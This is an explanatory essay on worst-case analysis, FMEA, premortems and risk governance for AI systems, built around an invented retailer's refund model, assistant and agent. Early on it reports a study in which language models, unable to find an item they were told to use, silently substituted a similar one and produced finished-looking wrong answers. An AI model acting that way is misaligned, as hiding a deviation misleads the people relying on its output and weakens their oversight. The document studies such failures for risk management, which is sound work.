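# Worst-case analysis, premortems and failure-mode analysis for severe AI failures

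## What worst-case analysis is for, and the terms it uses

Worst-case analysis is the study of the most damaging ways a system could fail. Engineers have used it on munitions, spacecraft and reactors since the mid-twentieth century, and managers later developed their own versions for projects and whole companies. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) now borrow from both traditions. Some of the methods are worksheets, some are diagrams, and one is a short meeting in which a team pretends that its plan has already gone wrong. All of them aim to find the few failures that would do the most harm while there is still time to add safeguards.

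AI teams usually measure how well their systems work with an average, such as the share of test questions a model gets right, which doesn't show how serious the errors are. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) gives the example of a model that scores 75% on a benchmark. The failures in the other 25% could be random or systematic, recoverable or catastrophic, and the score would be the same. Roig read 900 records of three language models doing office tasks such as querying databases. In some failures, the model issued a malformed command, which tends to halt the work, so somebody notices. In others, the model could not find the item it had been told to use and substituted a similar one without saying so, which can produce a wrong answer that looks finished.

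*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of the companies developing the most capable AI systems. Most of what these companies publish about risk consists of capability scores. A capability is a source of risk, so its score should be an input to a risk estimate. The estimate itself should measure harm and its likelihood, which a benchmark percentage does not do.

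### A refund system in three versions

A hypothetical retailer, whose figures are all invented, handles 100,000 refund requests a month. The average refund is $40, so the company pays out about $4 million in refunds each month. It introduces AI in stages.

Version 1 is a narrow model, meaning an AI model that does one fixed task. It scores each request for likely fraud. Staff review the requests that score above a cut-off, and the retailer's ordinary payment software pays the rest. Version 2 keeps that model and adds an assistant, a language model that drafts replies to customers for staff to edit and send. Version 3 is an agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with limited human direction. It looks up the order, decides the claim, issues the refund and writes to the customer.

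| Version | What it receives | What it can change directly | Where a person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: scoring model | The request and the customer's order history | A fraud score | Above the cut-off only |
| 2: drafting assistant | The request, the order, past messages and the refund policy | The text of a draft | Every draft, before sending |
| 3: refund agent | All of the above, plus the fraud score | Payments, order records and messages to customers | Only the cases that the agent passes to staff |

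The scoring model has no access to money, but its errors can still lose the retailer money because nobody reviews a request that scores low. Suppose the retailer is choosing between two such models, each right 99% of the time and therefore wrong about 1,000 times a month. With the first, every error delays an honest customer's $40 refund by two days while it waits for a reviewer. The second makes 600 errors of that sort. The other 400 come from a fraud ring that has learnt which claims for a $900 laptop score low, and sends back empty boxes. The payment software pays all 400 claims, so the retailer loses $360,000 even though the second model is as accurate as the first.

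The retailer still needs the average to decide how many reviewers to employ and to predict what most customers will experience, but it needs a separate inquiry to find the laptops.

### Three questions

The usual framework for that inquiry comes from nuclear-era risk analysis. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each possible answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x* that it would do. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

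R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Touzet and colleagues base their account of AI risk on this definition, and Paté-Cornell (2025) still cites it for quantitative work in general.

Kaplan and Garrick rejected the definition of risk as probability times consequence. They preferred "probability *and* consequence", and the refund agent shows why. In one scenario, the agent wrongly refuses 1,000 valid claims every month, and each costs $40 to put right, for a monthly total of $40,000. In another, a fault makes the agent pay every refund twice for a month before anyone notices. The loss is $4 million, and the retailer puts the chance at 1% in any given month. Probability times consequence is $40,000 in both scenarios, but the retailer can budget for the wrongful refusals as a running cost, while the double payments could use up its cash.

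Adding the two products gives an expected loss of $80,000 a month, but the retailer never loses that amount in an actual month. It loses $40,000 in 99 months out of 100 and just over $4 million in the other. To preserve this difference, Kaplan and Garrick put the scenarios in order of damage and plotted, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. Worst-case analysis concerns the far end of this curve, where damage is high and probability low. Since the probabilities are themselves uncertain, Kaplan and Garrick wanted a family of curves to show that uncertainty.

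Nobody has watched the retailer for 100 months, so the 1% is a degree of belief rather than an observed frequency. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish the two. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief, which they define by comparison with a lottery. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is exactly as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. On this view, a shortage of data is a reason to use probabilities. That matters for AI, where Touzet and colleagues trace most of the uncertainty to missing knowledge, since there is little accident history and developers cannot fully explain how their own models work. The lottery makes clear what a stated number means, but the number can still be wrong, and two careful analysts could give the double-payment fault probabilities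 that differ by a factor of 100.

The list of scenarios is never complete, either. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of nuclear accidents, worried about the scenarios its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that such scenarios exist but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because any alternative to a reactor has unlisted scenarios too. The same is true for a retailer that rejects the agent and keeps its clerks. Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding an "other" entry to the list and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. This replaces a vague worry with a specific question that people can debate, though there is very little evidence about a new kind of system.

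### Hazards, failures and controls

A hazard is a source or state of danger that can lead to harm if other conditions are met. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in the *Queen Elizabeth*. In the refund system, one hazard is the power to send money without a person checking, which is present even when nothing goes wrong.

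A failure mode is a specific way in which a component, step or system can fail to do what it should. People often confuse it with its cause or its effects. If the retailer trained its scoring model on data with no gift returns, that omission is the cause. The failure mode is that the model gives high fraud scores to honest people who return gifts. The effects spread from a held refund to a backlog for the reviewers and, in January, perhaps thousands of angry customers. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), long the standard American military text, likewise separates effects on the part itself, on the next level up and on the whole system.

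Analysts commonly rate a failure on three scales. Severity is how bad it would be, occurrence is how often they expect it, and detection is how likely it is to escape notice before it does harm. The detection scale can be confusing because a high rating usually means the failure is likely to be missed.

A control is any measure that prevents a failure, detects it or limits its damage. The retailer's cut-off for human review is one, and a daily comparison of refunds paid with goods received would be another. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are working. It can be small, but Kaplan and Garrick insisted that it never reaches zero. The number of controls can overstate how well a system is protected, because a single fault can defeat several of them at once. This is called a common-cause failure. For example, if the reviewers and the scoring model rely on the same order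 database, one corrupted record causes both to fail.

### Plausible and merely conceivable

Safety engineers distinguish between the worst-case scenario and the "worst credible" scenario. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a set of teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Haugen and Rausand define the worst-case scenario as the one with the most severe consequences that are physically possible, however unlikely it is. They define the worst credible scenario as the most damaging one that people find plausible or reasonably believable.

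For most decisions, the worst credible case is more useful than the worst conceivable one. Almost any failure can end in ruin if the analyst assumes enough bad luck, and a list on which every entry ends in ruin doesn't help set priorities. The military procedure is exposed to this problem because it defines severity as the worst potential consequence of a failure, not the typical one. Without some test of plausibility, every failure in the analysis would tend to get the top rating.

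"Reasonably believable" is a soft test because it depends on what the person judging knows. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was perfectly safe to reach in for his letters, but the people who had put the snake there knew it wasn't. A firmer test defines the plausible worst case as the most damaging outcome for which someone can state a credible chain of causes, from the hazard through each step to the harm. Touzet and colleagues similarly define scenario building as setting out the causal steps between hazard and harm.

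Whether the AI could plausibly empty the retailer's refund account over a weekend depends on what the system can access. For version 1, acting alone, this outcome is conceivable but not plausible, because the model only produces a score and no step lets a score move the whole balance. Its plausible worst case is closer to the laptop fraud, which would continue until somebody compared payments with returned stock. For version 2, the plausible worst case might be a draft that contains another customer's address and that a hurried employee sends unread. For version 3, emptying the account becomes plausible, because the agent has the payment tool and may work all weekend without supervision.

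An analyst can rule out a scenario by naming a step it needs that is missing, such as "this model holds no payment credentials". The reason is worth recording, since the next upgrade could make it false. Low probability is not a reason to rule out a scenario, because how likely something is and whether it can happen are separate questions, and dropping unlikely scenarios would remove the rare disasters that the exercise is meant to find.

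### Where the methods come from

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for examining a system part by part and recording on a worksheet how each part can fail, the causes and the effects. The US military issued a procedure for it in 1949. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, accepts that date but warns that published histories disagree about the year and the inventor; some credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, when Ford and Toyota were already using it. NASA adopted a version for the Apollo programme, and the method later spread to civil aviation and car making. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, report that hospitals have used it since the early 1990s.

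FMEA improves coverage because analysts must fill in a row for every part, including the dull ones. The Department of Defense said the method's first purpose was to find catastrophic and critical failures early enough for designers to remove them. It also acknowledged that analysts often finished too late, and worked too separately from the designers, to improve anything. The department's 1980 text excludes software, so anyone who applies FMEA to an AI model is adapting a method made for hardware.

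The research psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has already failed and the members explain why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) brought the exercise to a wide business readership, but Klein was using it before then. McDermott (2023) recalls that Klein, who then owned the company, introduced it without warning at a project meeting about twenty years earlier, and that a new graduate felt pressure to say something clever.

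Klein argued that projects fail partly because people who know about a weakness keep quiet during planning. In a premortem, the leader tells the team to assume the project has failed, so explaining why is no longer disloyal. This draws out knowledge that people already have, including knowledge about colleagues and budgets. In one session about a billion-dollar environmental project, an executive attributed the imagined failure to interest fading when the chief executive retired. An FMEA worksheet would probably not include that cause, but a premortem does not ensure that anyone has considered every component.

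Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the organisation-wide process for identifying, owning, accepting and reporting risks. Dickinson (2001), in *Enterprise Risk Management*, dates it to the mid-1990s, when a run of company failures and avoidable losses led regulators and investors to ask directors what risks they were taking. Britain responded with a voluntary code and Germany with a law. Before ERM, companies had long decided which risks to insure and, from the 1970s, which currency and interest-rate risks to protect against. They also had contingency plans for disasters. Separate departments handled these tasks, and ERM was an attempt to manage them together and tie them to the company's strategy.

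COSO, a joint committee of five American accounting and finance associations, gives a widely used definition of enterprise risk management (ERM) in *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004). It defines ERM as a process for identifying events that may affect the organisation and keeping risk within its risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk that its leaders have agreed to bear. ERM gives a company a way to act on findings about AI failures. The refund team may learn from a premortem that double payments could cost $4 million, but the team cannot decide whether the company should accept that risk. Under ERM, the company records the danger in a risk register, the maintained list of risks with their ratings, owners and controls, and refers it to people who can pay for a safeguard or accept the loss. COSO promises them only "reasonable assurance", partly because managers can override the process.

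## Deciding which losses are unacceptable and who owns them

Before the retailer's leaders can decide whether to accept a risk such as the double payments, the company needs a list of its AI systems, a list of the losses it is determined to avoid, a scale for comparing those losses and a limit on the risk it will bear. It also needs an owner for each system and someone with the power to stop a launch. Most of this should exist before anyone starts looking for failures, because people who write a severity scale after finding an awkward failure will be tempted to make that failure look tolerable.

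### What the frameworks ask for

Several published frameworks cover this set-up. The most detailed recent one for ordinary companies comes from the accounting committee COSO. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026) applies COSO's 2013 internal control framework to AI that generates text, images or code. Internal control means the checks that keep a company's operations, reports and legal compliance reliable. The 2013 framework has 17 principles grouped into five components.

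| Component | Principles | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | 5, on ethics, board oversight, authority, competence and accountability | The operations director owns the agent and has the authority to change it |
| Risk assessment | 4, on objectives, risks, fraud and significant change | The team repeats its analysis when the vendor updates the model |
| Control activities | 3, on choosing controls, controlling technology and writing procedures | Staff approve any refund above a set amount |
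| Information and communication | 3, on good information and on informing people inside and outside the company | The retailer records which version of the model decided each claim |
| Monitoring activities | 2, on evaluating controls and reporting weaknesses | A reviewer rechecks a sample of paid claims every month |

Emett adds a way to sort AI uses by what the software does, since product names change too quickly to be useful. The eight capability types are extracting data, transforming it, processing transactions, carrying out workflows, making judgements and forecasts, monitoring, retrieving knowledge, and working with a person through chat. The retailer's drafting assistant retrieves the refund policy and works with a person. The refund agent also processes transactions and carries out a workflow, so it has the risks of those types too, including "threshold creep", in which the software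 gradually handles more cases without review.

The guidance then gives six steps for the company to repeat in a cycle: set up governance, inventory the uses of AI, assess their risks, design controls, put the controls into operation, and monitor them. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises companies to treat the guidance, which COSO released on 23 February 2026, as an extension of the 2013 framework and not as a rulebook. The guidance doesn't explicitly cover the retailer's fraud-scoring model, because the model isn't generative, although Emett thinks that many of the principles carry over. If the retailer inventoried only its generative AI, it would leave out the model that let the laptop fraud through.

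ISO 31000, a general guideline on risk from the international standards body ISO, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Users first set their criteria for judging risk, then identify, analyse, evaluate and treat the risks, consulting the people affected along the way. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers AI management, and an outside auditor can certify that a company complies with it. It requires companies to assess the consequences of their AI systems for individuals, groups and society, as well as the risks to the company itself.

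In 2023 the US standards agency NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have since adapted the framework for AI agents.

None of these documents reports a trial in which companies that followed it had fewer serious failures than companies that didn't. There is also some evidence that risk programmes can have little practical effect. On 4 May 2026, COSO (2026) announced *From Guidance to Action*, a paper on making ERM more useful in decisions, based on a global survey of risk professionals and interviews with senior executives. According to Lamb (2026), in *COSO Releases Board Governance and ERM Guidance*, the findings show how little ERM programmes influence business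 decisions. The retailer could sensibly test its own set-up by checking whether that set-up has ever led it to delay or change a launch.

### Listing the systems

An inventory should include the AI systems that the company already runs and those it plans to use. Emett recommends regular scans and surveys to find "shadow AI", the tools that staff have adopted without approval. Each entry records the system's capability type, owner, objective, data sources, model, deployment, criticality, dependencies on other systems and change log. In a sample entry, the accounts payable team owns a tool of moderate criticality that reads suppliers' invoices.

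The sample has no field for what the tool can change. The retailer should add one, because that is the main difference between its drafting assistant and its refund agent. It should also record dependencies carefully. If the entries for the scoring model and the refund agent both list the same order database, the retailer has found a possible common-cause failure before starting the analysis.

Emett suggests also asking at this stage whether the task needs generative AI at all. Ordinary software can refund a customer when the warehouse scans a returned parcel, and it will do the same thing every time. If that covers, say, 70% of the retailer's claims, the agent needs to handle only the other 30%, and the retailer can give it access to much less money.

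No inventory will be complete. In *Why Traditional AI Risk Frameworks Are Breaking Down*, a People Managing People podcast interview, the AI ethics consultant Reid Blackman argued that companies can't predict every way staff will use general-purpose tools, and that agents make this worse because staff can now build their own. But the retailer can list the accounts that hold money and customer data and find out which software has credentials for them. A survey may miss an agent that an employee built, but the agent can't issue refunds without access to the payment system.

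### Naming the losses and writing a scale

The next list should be short, and it should describe outcomes rather than causes. "The model makes something up" is a failure mode, and it may do no harm at all. The retailer's leaders might settle on four losses:

- Someone dies or suffers a serious injury because of how the company handled a claim.
- The company loses more cash than it can replace.
- Honest customers lose money, privacy or access to services because the company treated them as fraudsters or exposed their details.
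- A court or regulator stops the company from trading.

Injury belongs among the losses considered for a refund system, because companies often first learn that a product is dangerous from refund requests. Suppose 12 customers ask for their money back on a $40 heater because it started to smoke. The refund agent pays each of them promptly and closes the case. Nobody responsible for product safety sees the messages, the retailer keeps selling the heater, and one of the heaters sets fire to a house. This is a plausible worst case because every step is credible, and it happens while the agent is doing what its designers asked.

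A severity scale lets people compare losses of different kinds. Each level needs a concrete definition, because a word like "serious" means different things to an accountant and a lawyer. The scale below is for the invented retailer, which holds $3 million in cash reserves.

| Level | Money lost by the retailer or its customers | Injury | Rights | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: minor | Under $10,000 | None | Honest customers wait a few extra days for refunds | Ordinary complaints |
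| 2: moderate | $10,000 to under $100,000 | Someone needs first aid | Honest customers don't get refunds they are owed | A regulator sends a warning |
| 3: serious | $100,000 to under $1 million | Someone needs medical treatment | A customer's address or payment details reach a stranger | A regulator opens an investigation |
| 4: severe | $1 million to under $3 million | Someone suffers a permanent injury | The retailer falsely reports 100 or more customers for fraud, or treats customers worse because of race, sex or disability | The retailer faces a large fine or a group lawsuit |
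| 5: catastrophic | $3 million or more | Someone dies | Thousands of people lose access to credit or another essential service | Prosecutors bring criminal charges, or a court stops the retailer from trading |

The retailer assigns each failure the most severe level it reaches in any column. If it averaged the columns instead, a death that cost little money and broke no law would be rated moderate.

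The analyst should rate the whole failure, from when it starts until somebody is likely to notice it, up to a limit of one year. Rating single incidents hides failures that do a little damage many times. One wrongly refused $40 claim is trivial, but the agent's 1,000 wrongful refusals a month would cost $480,000 over a year, which is level 3. The laptop fraud costs $360,000 a month, so if the retailer counts its stock only once a quarter, the loss reaches $1.08 million, which is level 4. A monthly count would bring it back to level 3 without any change to the AI.

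When a table puts a death on the same row as $3 million, the same people must decide on both, and nobody below them can approve either. Some people will object to the pairing, but it doesn't put a price on a death or mean that the company would accept a death to avoid a $3 million loss. The thresholds are still judgements, and the leaders who will have to live with them should set them.

### Whose losses count

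The retailer could have written a simpler scale that measured only its own losses. The results would have been quite different.

| Failure | Cost to the retailer | Level on that cost alone | Level on the full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system pays every refund twice for a month | $4 million | 5 | 5 |
| A fraud ring sends back empty laptop boxes for a quarter | $1.08 million | 4 | 4 |
| An employee sends a draft that contains another customer's address | A few hundred dollars | 1 | 3 |
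| The retailer reports 300 honest customers to a fraud database that lenders use | $12,000 | 2 | 4 |
| The agent refunds smoking heaters and tells nobody | $480 | 1 | 5 |

Guidance on internal control tends towards the narrower view because it is meant to help a company meet its own objectives. Emett wants companies to set ethical limits and measure fairness, but the guidance's list of generative AI risks describes bias as a source of "legal, regulatory, or reputational exposure" that can also lead to poor decisions, which reduce revenue or raise costs. The list refers only indirectly to the people treated unfairly. NIST, by contrast, lists harm to people and ecosystems alongside harm to organisations, and the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 starts with the people affected.

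A firm that counts only its own losses can miss harm to other people. There is a reasonable case for doing so, because fines, lawsuits and lost customers turn much of that harm into a cost for the company, and managers know how to deal with costs. But often this doesn't happen. The 300 customers in the fraud database may never learn why a lender turned them down, in which case they can't sue. Where the harm to each person is small, a lawsuit may cost more than it could recover. Some companies can also afford the penalty. Blackman told People Managing People that even a $100 million fine would be "couch cushions" for Meta, and he conceded that no argument will persuade every company to take AI governance seriously.

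Separate columns for injury and rights keep these harms visible, but somebody still has to fill them in. The retailer knows how much staff time a wrongful fraud report takes. It probably doesn't know how one affects a family applying for a mortgage. It could ask a consumer group, a debt adviser, or some of the customers who have been wrongly reported.

### Setting a limit

A usable statement of risk appetite gives a limit for each level of severity. The retailer's board, for example, might accept up to $50,000 a month in routine errors and no more than a one-in-1,000 chance per year of any level 5 loss. Companies often state their risk appetite in one sentence of an annual report, such as "we have a low appetite for operational risk", which no one can use to decide whether to launch an agent.

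The agent's wrongful refusals cost $40,000 a month, so they fall inside the first limit. The double-payment fault does not come close to meeting the second. A 1% chance each month gives the following chance of at least one such month in a year:

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114

That is about 11%, or more than 100 times what the board will accept. To meet the board's limit, the fault would have to occur less than once in about 12,000 months on average. The retailer could never show this by observation or by citing an engineer's assurance that the fault is now "very unlikely".

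Reducing the damage is easier. The retailer pays about $133,000 in refunds on a normal day. If the payment software caps refunds at $180,000 a day, and someone investigates whenever refunds reach the cap, a double-payment fault can waste about $90,000 before it stops. That is a level 2 loss, so the board's limit for catastrophes no longer applies. This assumes that the cap works and that the person who gets the alert doesn't just raise the cap.

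Emett expects companies to set several tolerances for each AI system instead of a single pass mark, such as limits on inaccuracy, data leakage, bias and how quickly the model changes. This suits the refund agent, which could stay within its error budget while making most of its errors against customers who write in poor English.

Risk appetite also has a moral limit. A board can put the owners' money at risk because the owners appointed it to make such choices, but the customers in the fraud database have not agreed to any risk and get no share of the savings. It therefore makes sense for the retailer to set stricter limits on harm to outsiders than on its own losses, and to write down its reasons when it accepts any such risk.

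### Owners and the power to stop

Every system in the inventory needs an owner, and Emett wants that owner to have the authority to change the system and be accountable for the results. Companies often give these to different people. If the retailer makes a customer service manager responsible for the agent's mistakes but only the technology department can alter the agent, the manager can do little to prevent them. Emett also recommends a matrix showing who is responsible for each of the less visible parts, including the agent's standing instructions and the documents it consults. A one-line change to those instructions can alter who gets a refund, so each change needs a record, an approval and a way to undo it.

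The usual way to divide the work among departments is the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The teams that build and run a system are the first line and own its risks. The second line consists of specialists in fields such as risk and compliance, who advise the first line and challenge its judgements. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board, so that the managers it is checking can't suppress its findings.

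At the retailer, the operations director owns the agent and the refund team analyses its failures. The head of risk checks the analysis, and might ask why the team put the double-payment fault at 1% and not 5%. An internal auditor later tests whether the daily cap exists and whether anyone has increased it. If the head of risk writes the analysis because the refund team is too busy, the company loses its independent review of that analysis. A small firm with no internal auditors will need to hire someone from outside. Larger firms have them, and *Internal audit shifts toward high-risk areas like AI* (Cohn, 2026) reports that internal auditors are giving more attention to AI.

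Real companies are less orderly than this. Blackman described a bank where the head of AI innovation was building a responsible AI programme until the model risk department found out and claimed the subject. At other clients, a department head refused to carry out a policy the company had passed. Boards may not be able to settle such disputes well. Blackman told People Managing People that he is "blown away" by how little the boards he meets know about AI. That is one consultant's impression, but a board must be able to follow the calculation of double payments to set a meaningful limit on them.

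Naming an owner in advance does not settle who is to blame afterwards. Blackman compares an agent's failure to a helicopter crash, which could be due to the design, the manufacture, the maintenance or the pilot. An agent's failure could likewise be due to a model from one company, tools from others or changes made in-house. He thinks whoever approves the launch bears much of the responsibility, except for failures they couldn't reasonably have foreseen. The approver therefore has a strong reason to ask for a written analysis, which shows what was foreseeable at the time.

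It is risky to give the person who most wants the system to succeed the power both to approve a launch and to stop one. Emett recommends that a committee with members from legal, compliance, technology, risk and operations approve high-impact uses of AI. Oversight bodies should also be able to challenge assumptions, ask for independent validation and order corrections. NIST goes further and says that where the risk is unacceptable, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk.

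The retailer could let the head of risk block any launch that breaks one of the board's limits. The chief executive could overrule the block for losses up to level 4, but only in writing and with a copy to the board. The written record wouldn't prevent a bad override, but it would let the board see it. Only the board could overrule a block for level 5 losses.

For a system that is already running, the power to stop it should belong to whoever is on duty, because a committee that meets once a month can't act in time when the agent starts paying refunds twice on a Saturday night. The person on duty needs a switch they know how to use and an assurance that nobody will punish them for a false alarm. An operations director whose bonus depends on the share of claims the agent handles will tend to see a pause as a personal loss. Emett recommends that performance targets include accuracy, safety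 and compliance as well as adoption.

### Starting from nightmares instead

Blackman, who taught philosophy before founding the consultancy Virtue, thinks most companies should not begin with a firm-wide programme. He spent years helping large organisations write the sort of policy he now criticises. Speaking to People Managing People, he dismissed two chapters of his first book that defended that approach.

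His main complaint is that companies make AI policy too slowly. He said a large company takes at least a year to pass one, though the fastest he has seen took nine months. Explaining the policy to each department can then take years more. One Fortune 500 client rewrote its policy for generative AI, and he considered the result perhaps the most robust that any client had passed. But AI agents arrived while he was helping the client introduce it, and the policy was out of date. Fixed procedures also suit agents badly because every agent has different tools and permissions. He suggested that perhaps ten of the 20 procedures on a list will apply to a given agent, and that the list will leave out another ten it needs.

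He also finds these programmes vague. They tend to start with values such as fairness and transparency, and senior executives give contradictory answers when someone asks what fair AI would look like. Consultants then turn the values into procedures, and the executives lose interest. Blackman's alternative, the Ethical Nightmare Challenge, consists of three questions:

1. What are the ethical nightmares that AI could cause here?
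2. What resources do we have to avoid them?
3. How will we train people to use those resources?

Blackman (2025) made a similar argument in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Organizations Aren't Ready for the Risks of Agentic AI*, urging companies to identify ethical risks, develop internal resources and improve their employees' skills. In the later version, people can ask the questions at the level of a project, a department or a whole company. For a particular AI system, a team from the department concerned, data science, legal, risk and compliance works through a seven-step worksheet, ideally with someone from the vendor if the company is buying the system. The team lists the nightmares and scores each for likelihood and impact to decide which to deal with first. A company can try this with two or three teams in a ten-week pilot, without waiting for the board.

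COSO's approach differs from Blackman's mainly in what comes first. Emett would start by setting up governance for the whole organisation, whereas Blackman would have the refund team start on Monday. Like Blackman, Emett recommends asking "What if…?" about each use of AI and involving people from several departments. A nightmare team that scores impact also needs a severity scale, or its members will each use their own.

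Almost all the evidence for Blackman's method comes from Blackman himself. He says that the exercise has been "eye-opening for a lot of people", but he has not reported how many failures it found or prevented, or how the companies that used it compared with those that did something else. He also has a commercial interest in the method, since his company delivers it to clients and the website of the trademarked Ethical Nightmare Challenge offers courses in how to lead it. COSO's guidance has similar weaknesses. It relies on illustrative cases, and one of its five authors works for Ernst & Young, which sells audits.

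Blackman answers that a pilot is cheap and that a company can drop it if it doesn't help. That is fair, but the company needs a way to tell whether it helped. Ten weeks without a failure would prove very little. If the double-payment fault has a 1% chance of occurring each month, there is a roughly 98% chance that it won't occur during the pilot, even if the team changes nothing. The retailer would learn more by counting the failures the team found that earlier reviews had missed, and how many of those led to a change in the system.

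Another objection is that avoiding nightmares is a low standard. A company could prevent every disaster on its list and still wrongly refuse 1,000 honest customers a month. Blackman replies that people agree much more easily about what would be terrible than about what would be ideal, and that the prospect of something terrible motivates them. This is probably right, and it is a good reason to begin with nightmares, but not a reason to consider only nightmares.

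The method handles diffuse harms less well. Few people would call a two-day delay to a $40 refund a nightmare, even if the delays fall mostly on customers from one ethnic group. Blackman imagines a personnel department discovering that its AI had systematically kept women over 40 from getting interviews. Each rejection would have looked ordinary, and people would recognize the nightmare only once someone described the pattern. A team can therefore include some diffuse harms by asking about patterns as well as events. But someone has to think of the pattern first, and the people in the room may not belong to the group that would suffer from it. Measuring the delays for different groups of customers is a more dependable way to find such a pattern.

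Blackman would start small, creating teams only for systems that are obviously high-risk. But the retailer's scoring model looks minor, so it might never get a team, and the laptop fraud would go unexamined. The company would need at least a rough inventory to see how much depends on the scores. The refund team could still hold its first session this week, while the board works on the limits, and give the board specific failures to consider when setting them.

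## Running a premortem and judging its results

The refund team could run a premortem as its first session, which needs a room, some paper and between half an hour and half a day. Klein described the basic exercise in a two-page article, and contractors at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility, adopted it soon afterwards. Their industry body, the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), later published *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a fuller guide with results from 39 sessions.

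Simply inviting criticism often fails. In 2022 McDermott attended a class where Klein gave people time to read the agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke, but when Klein asked who had silently questioned the agenda, many people raised their hands, including McDermott.

### Choosing the people and the moment

EFCOG recommends starting with the project team and including someone from every function, including training and operations. It also recommends adding "wild card" members, people from outside the project with broad experience who will challenge the insiders. If the retailer invited only the people who built its fraud-scoring model, they would know the model well but probably wouldn't mention the warehouse.

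Groups also tend to discuss what all their members already know. In planning meetings during the H1N1 flu pandemic, members dwelt on news reports that everyone had read and neglected information that only some of them had, according to *With biases all around, how can you ensure sound preparedness decisions?*, a column from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Outsiders don't need technical training to help. Andrew Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, describes a cybersecurity premortem in which people with no IT background contributed readily.

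EFCOG advises holding the session early, once people understand the plan but before they have committed to it, because criticism then sounds less like blame. But the team also knows less at that stage. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) cites David Collingridge's "dilemma of control": nobody can foresee the need to change a technology while it is still easy to change, and by the time the need is obvious, change is expensive. Andrew Dickinson suggests repeating the exercise halfway through a project, as a "midmortem". He collected comments on the idea from 14 executive MBA students but did not test whether it finds more risks. For an AI system, the end of a pilot would be a sensible time to repeat it, because staff will have seen some real errors by then.

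### Running the meeting

A senior member of the project begins with a briefing. EFCOG wants the briefing to cover the first period of operation as well as the project itself, since a fault that appears only in use can still be crippling. If a briefing on an AI model ends at launch, it will leave out retraining, vendor updates and fraudsters' attempts to adapt. The briefing can also turn into a sales pitch, which makes criticism feel rude.

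The leader should mention at this point that the group will finish by working on safeguards. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a pilot workshop on AI for biosurveillance, the monitoring of disease threats. Groups proposed useful systems, then looked for ways to misuse them, and then for remedies. The organisers found that people discussed the problems more candidly because they knew from the start that they would get a chance to fix them. This evidence comes from a single workshop, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

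Next, the leader announces that the project has failed. EFCOG's facilitators describe a failure so bad that team members avoid each other's eyes in the street, with lawsuits under way and people losing their jobs. McDermott prefers a playful version in which a crystal ball shows the failure but not its cause. In both versions, the leader treats the failure as certain. Asking what *might* go wrong would turn the exercise back into an ordinary critique.

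The failure statement can also be too general. People who hear only that the project "failed" may explain why it was late. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) reports on ten teams making computer games, whose reasons for failure mainly concerned the execution of the design, communication within the team and the complexity of the game. Those reasons are useful to a game team, but a retailer looking for its worst losses could instead hold a separate round for each one, such as a serious injury to a customer, and name that loss in the statement. The experiments described below did not test this adaptation.

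Everyone then silently writes down reasons for the failure. EFCOG allows up to 20 minutes and moves on when fewer than a fifth of the people are writing at any one time. McDermott allows two minutes, which may be enough for the obvious causes of an ordinary project failure, but a team looking for rare causes should probably allow longer. If people talk during this step, the group tends to follow its most vocal members.

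Vague answers are the other common problem. McDermott, who works at the research organisation MITRE, tells people to go beyond "budget, time, or management". MITRE (2018) supplies prompts such as who is surprised that we failed, who is glad, and what we did not do. Asking who is glad is particularly useful for a fraud model, because fraudsters would be glad if it failed.

The leader goes round the table, starting with the project manager, and each person reads out one reason that nobody has yet given, until the lists run out. EFCOG warns that if the first speaker read a whole list, it might use up everyone else's reasons. The leader writes each reason where everyone can see it and stops anyone who starts to defend the plan.

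Klein gives an example from a project to supply military planners with new algorithms. A man who had said nothing during a long kick-off meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

If people are uncomfortable even reading their ideas aloud, for example because their manager is known for holding grudges, they can exchange them on paper. *How will the Rural Transitions Nurse Program fail?*, by Gilmartin, Lippman and colleagues, describes a "brainwriting" premortem of this kind for a nursing programme at five health facilities for American veterans.

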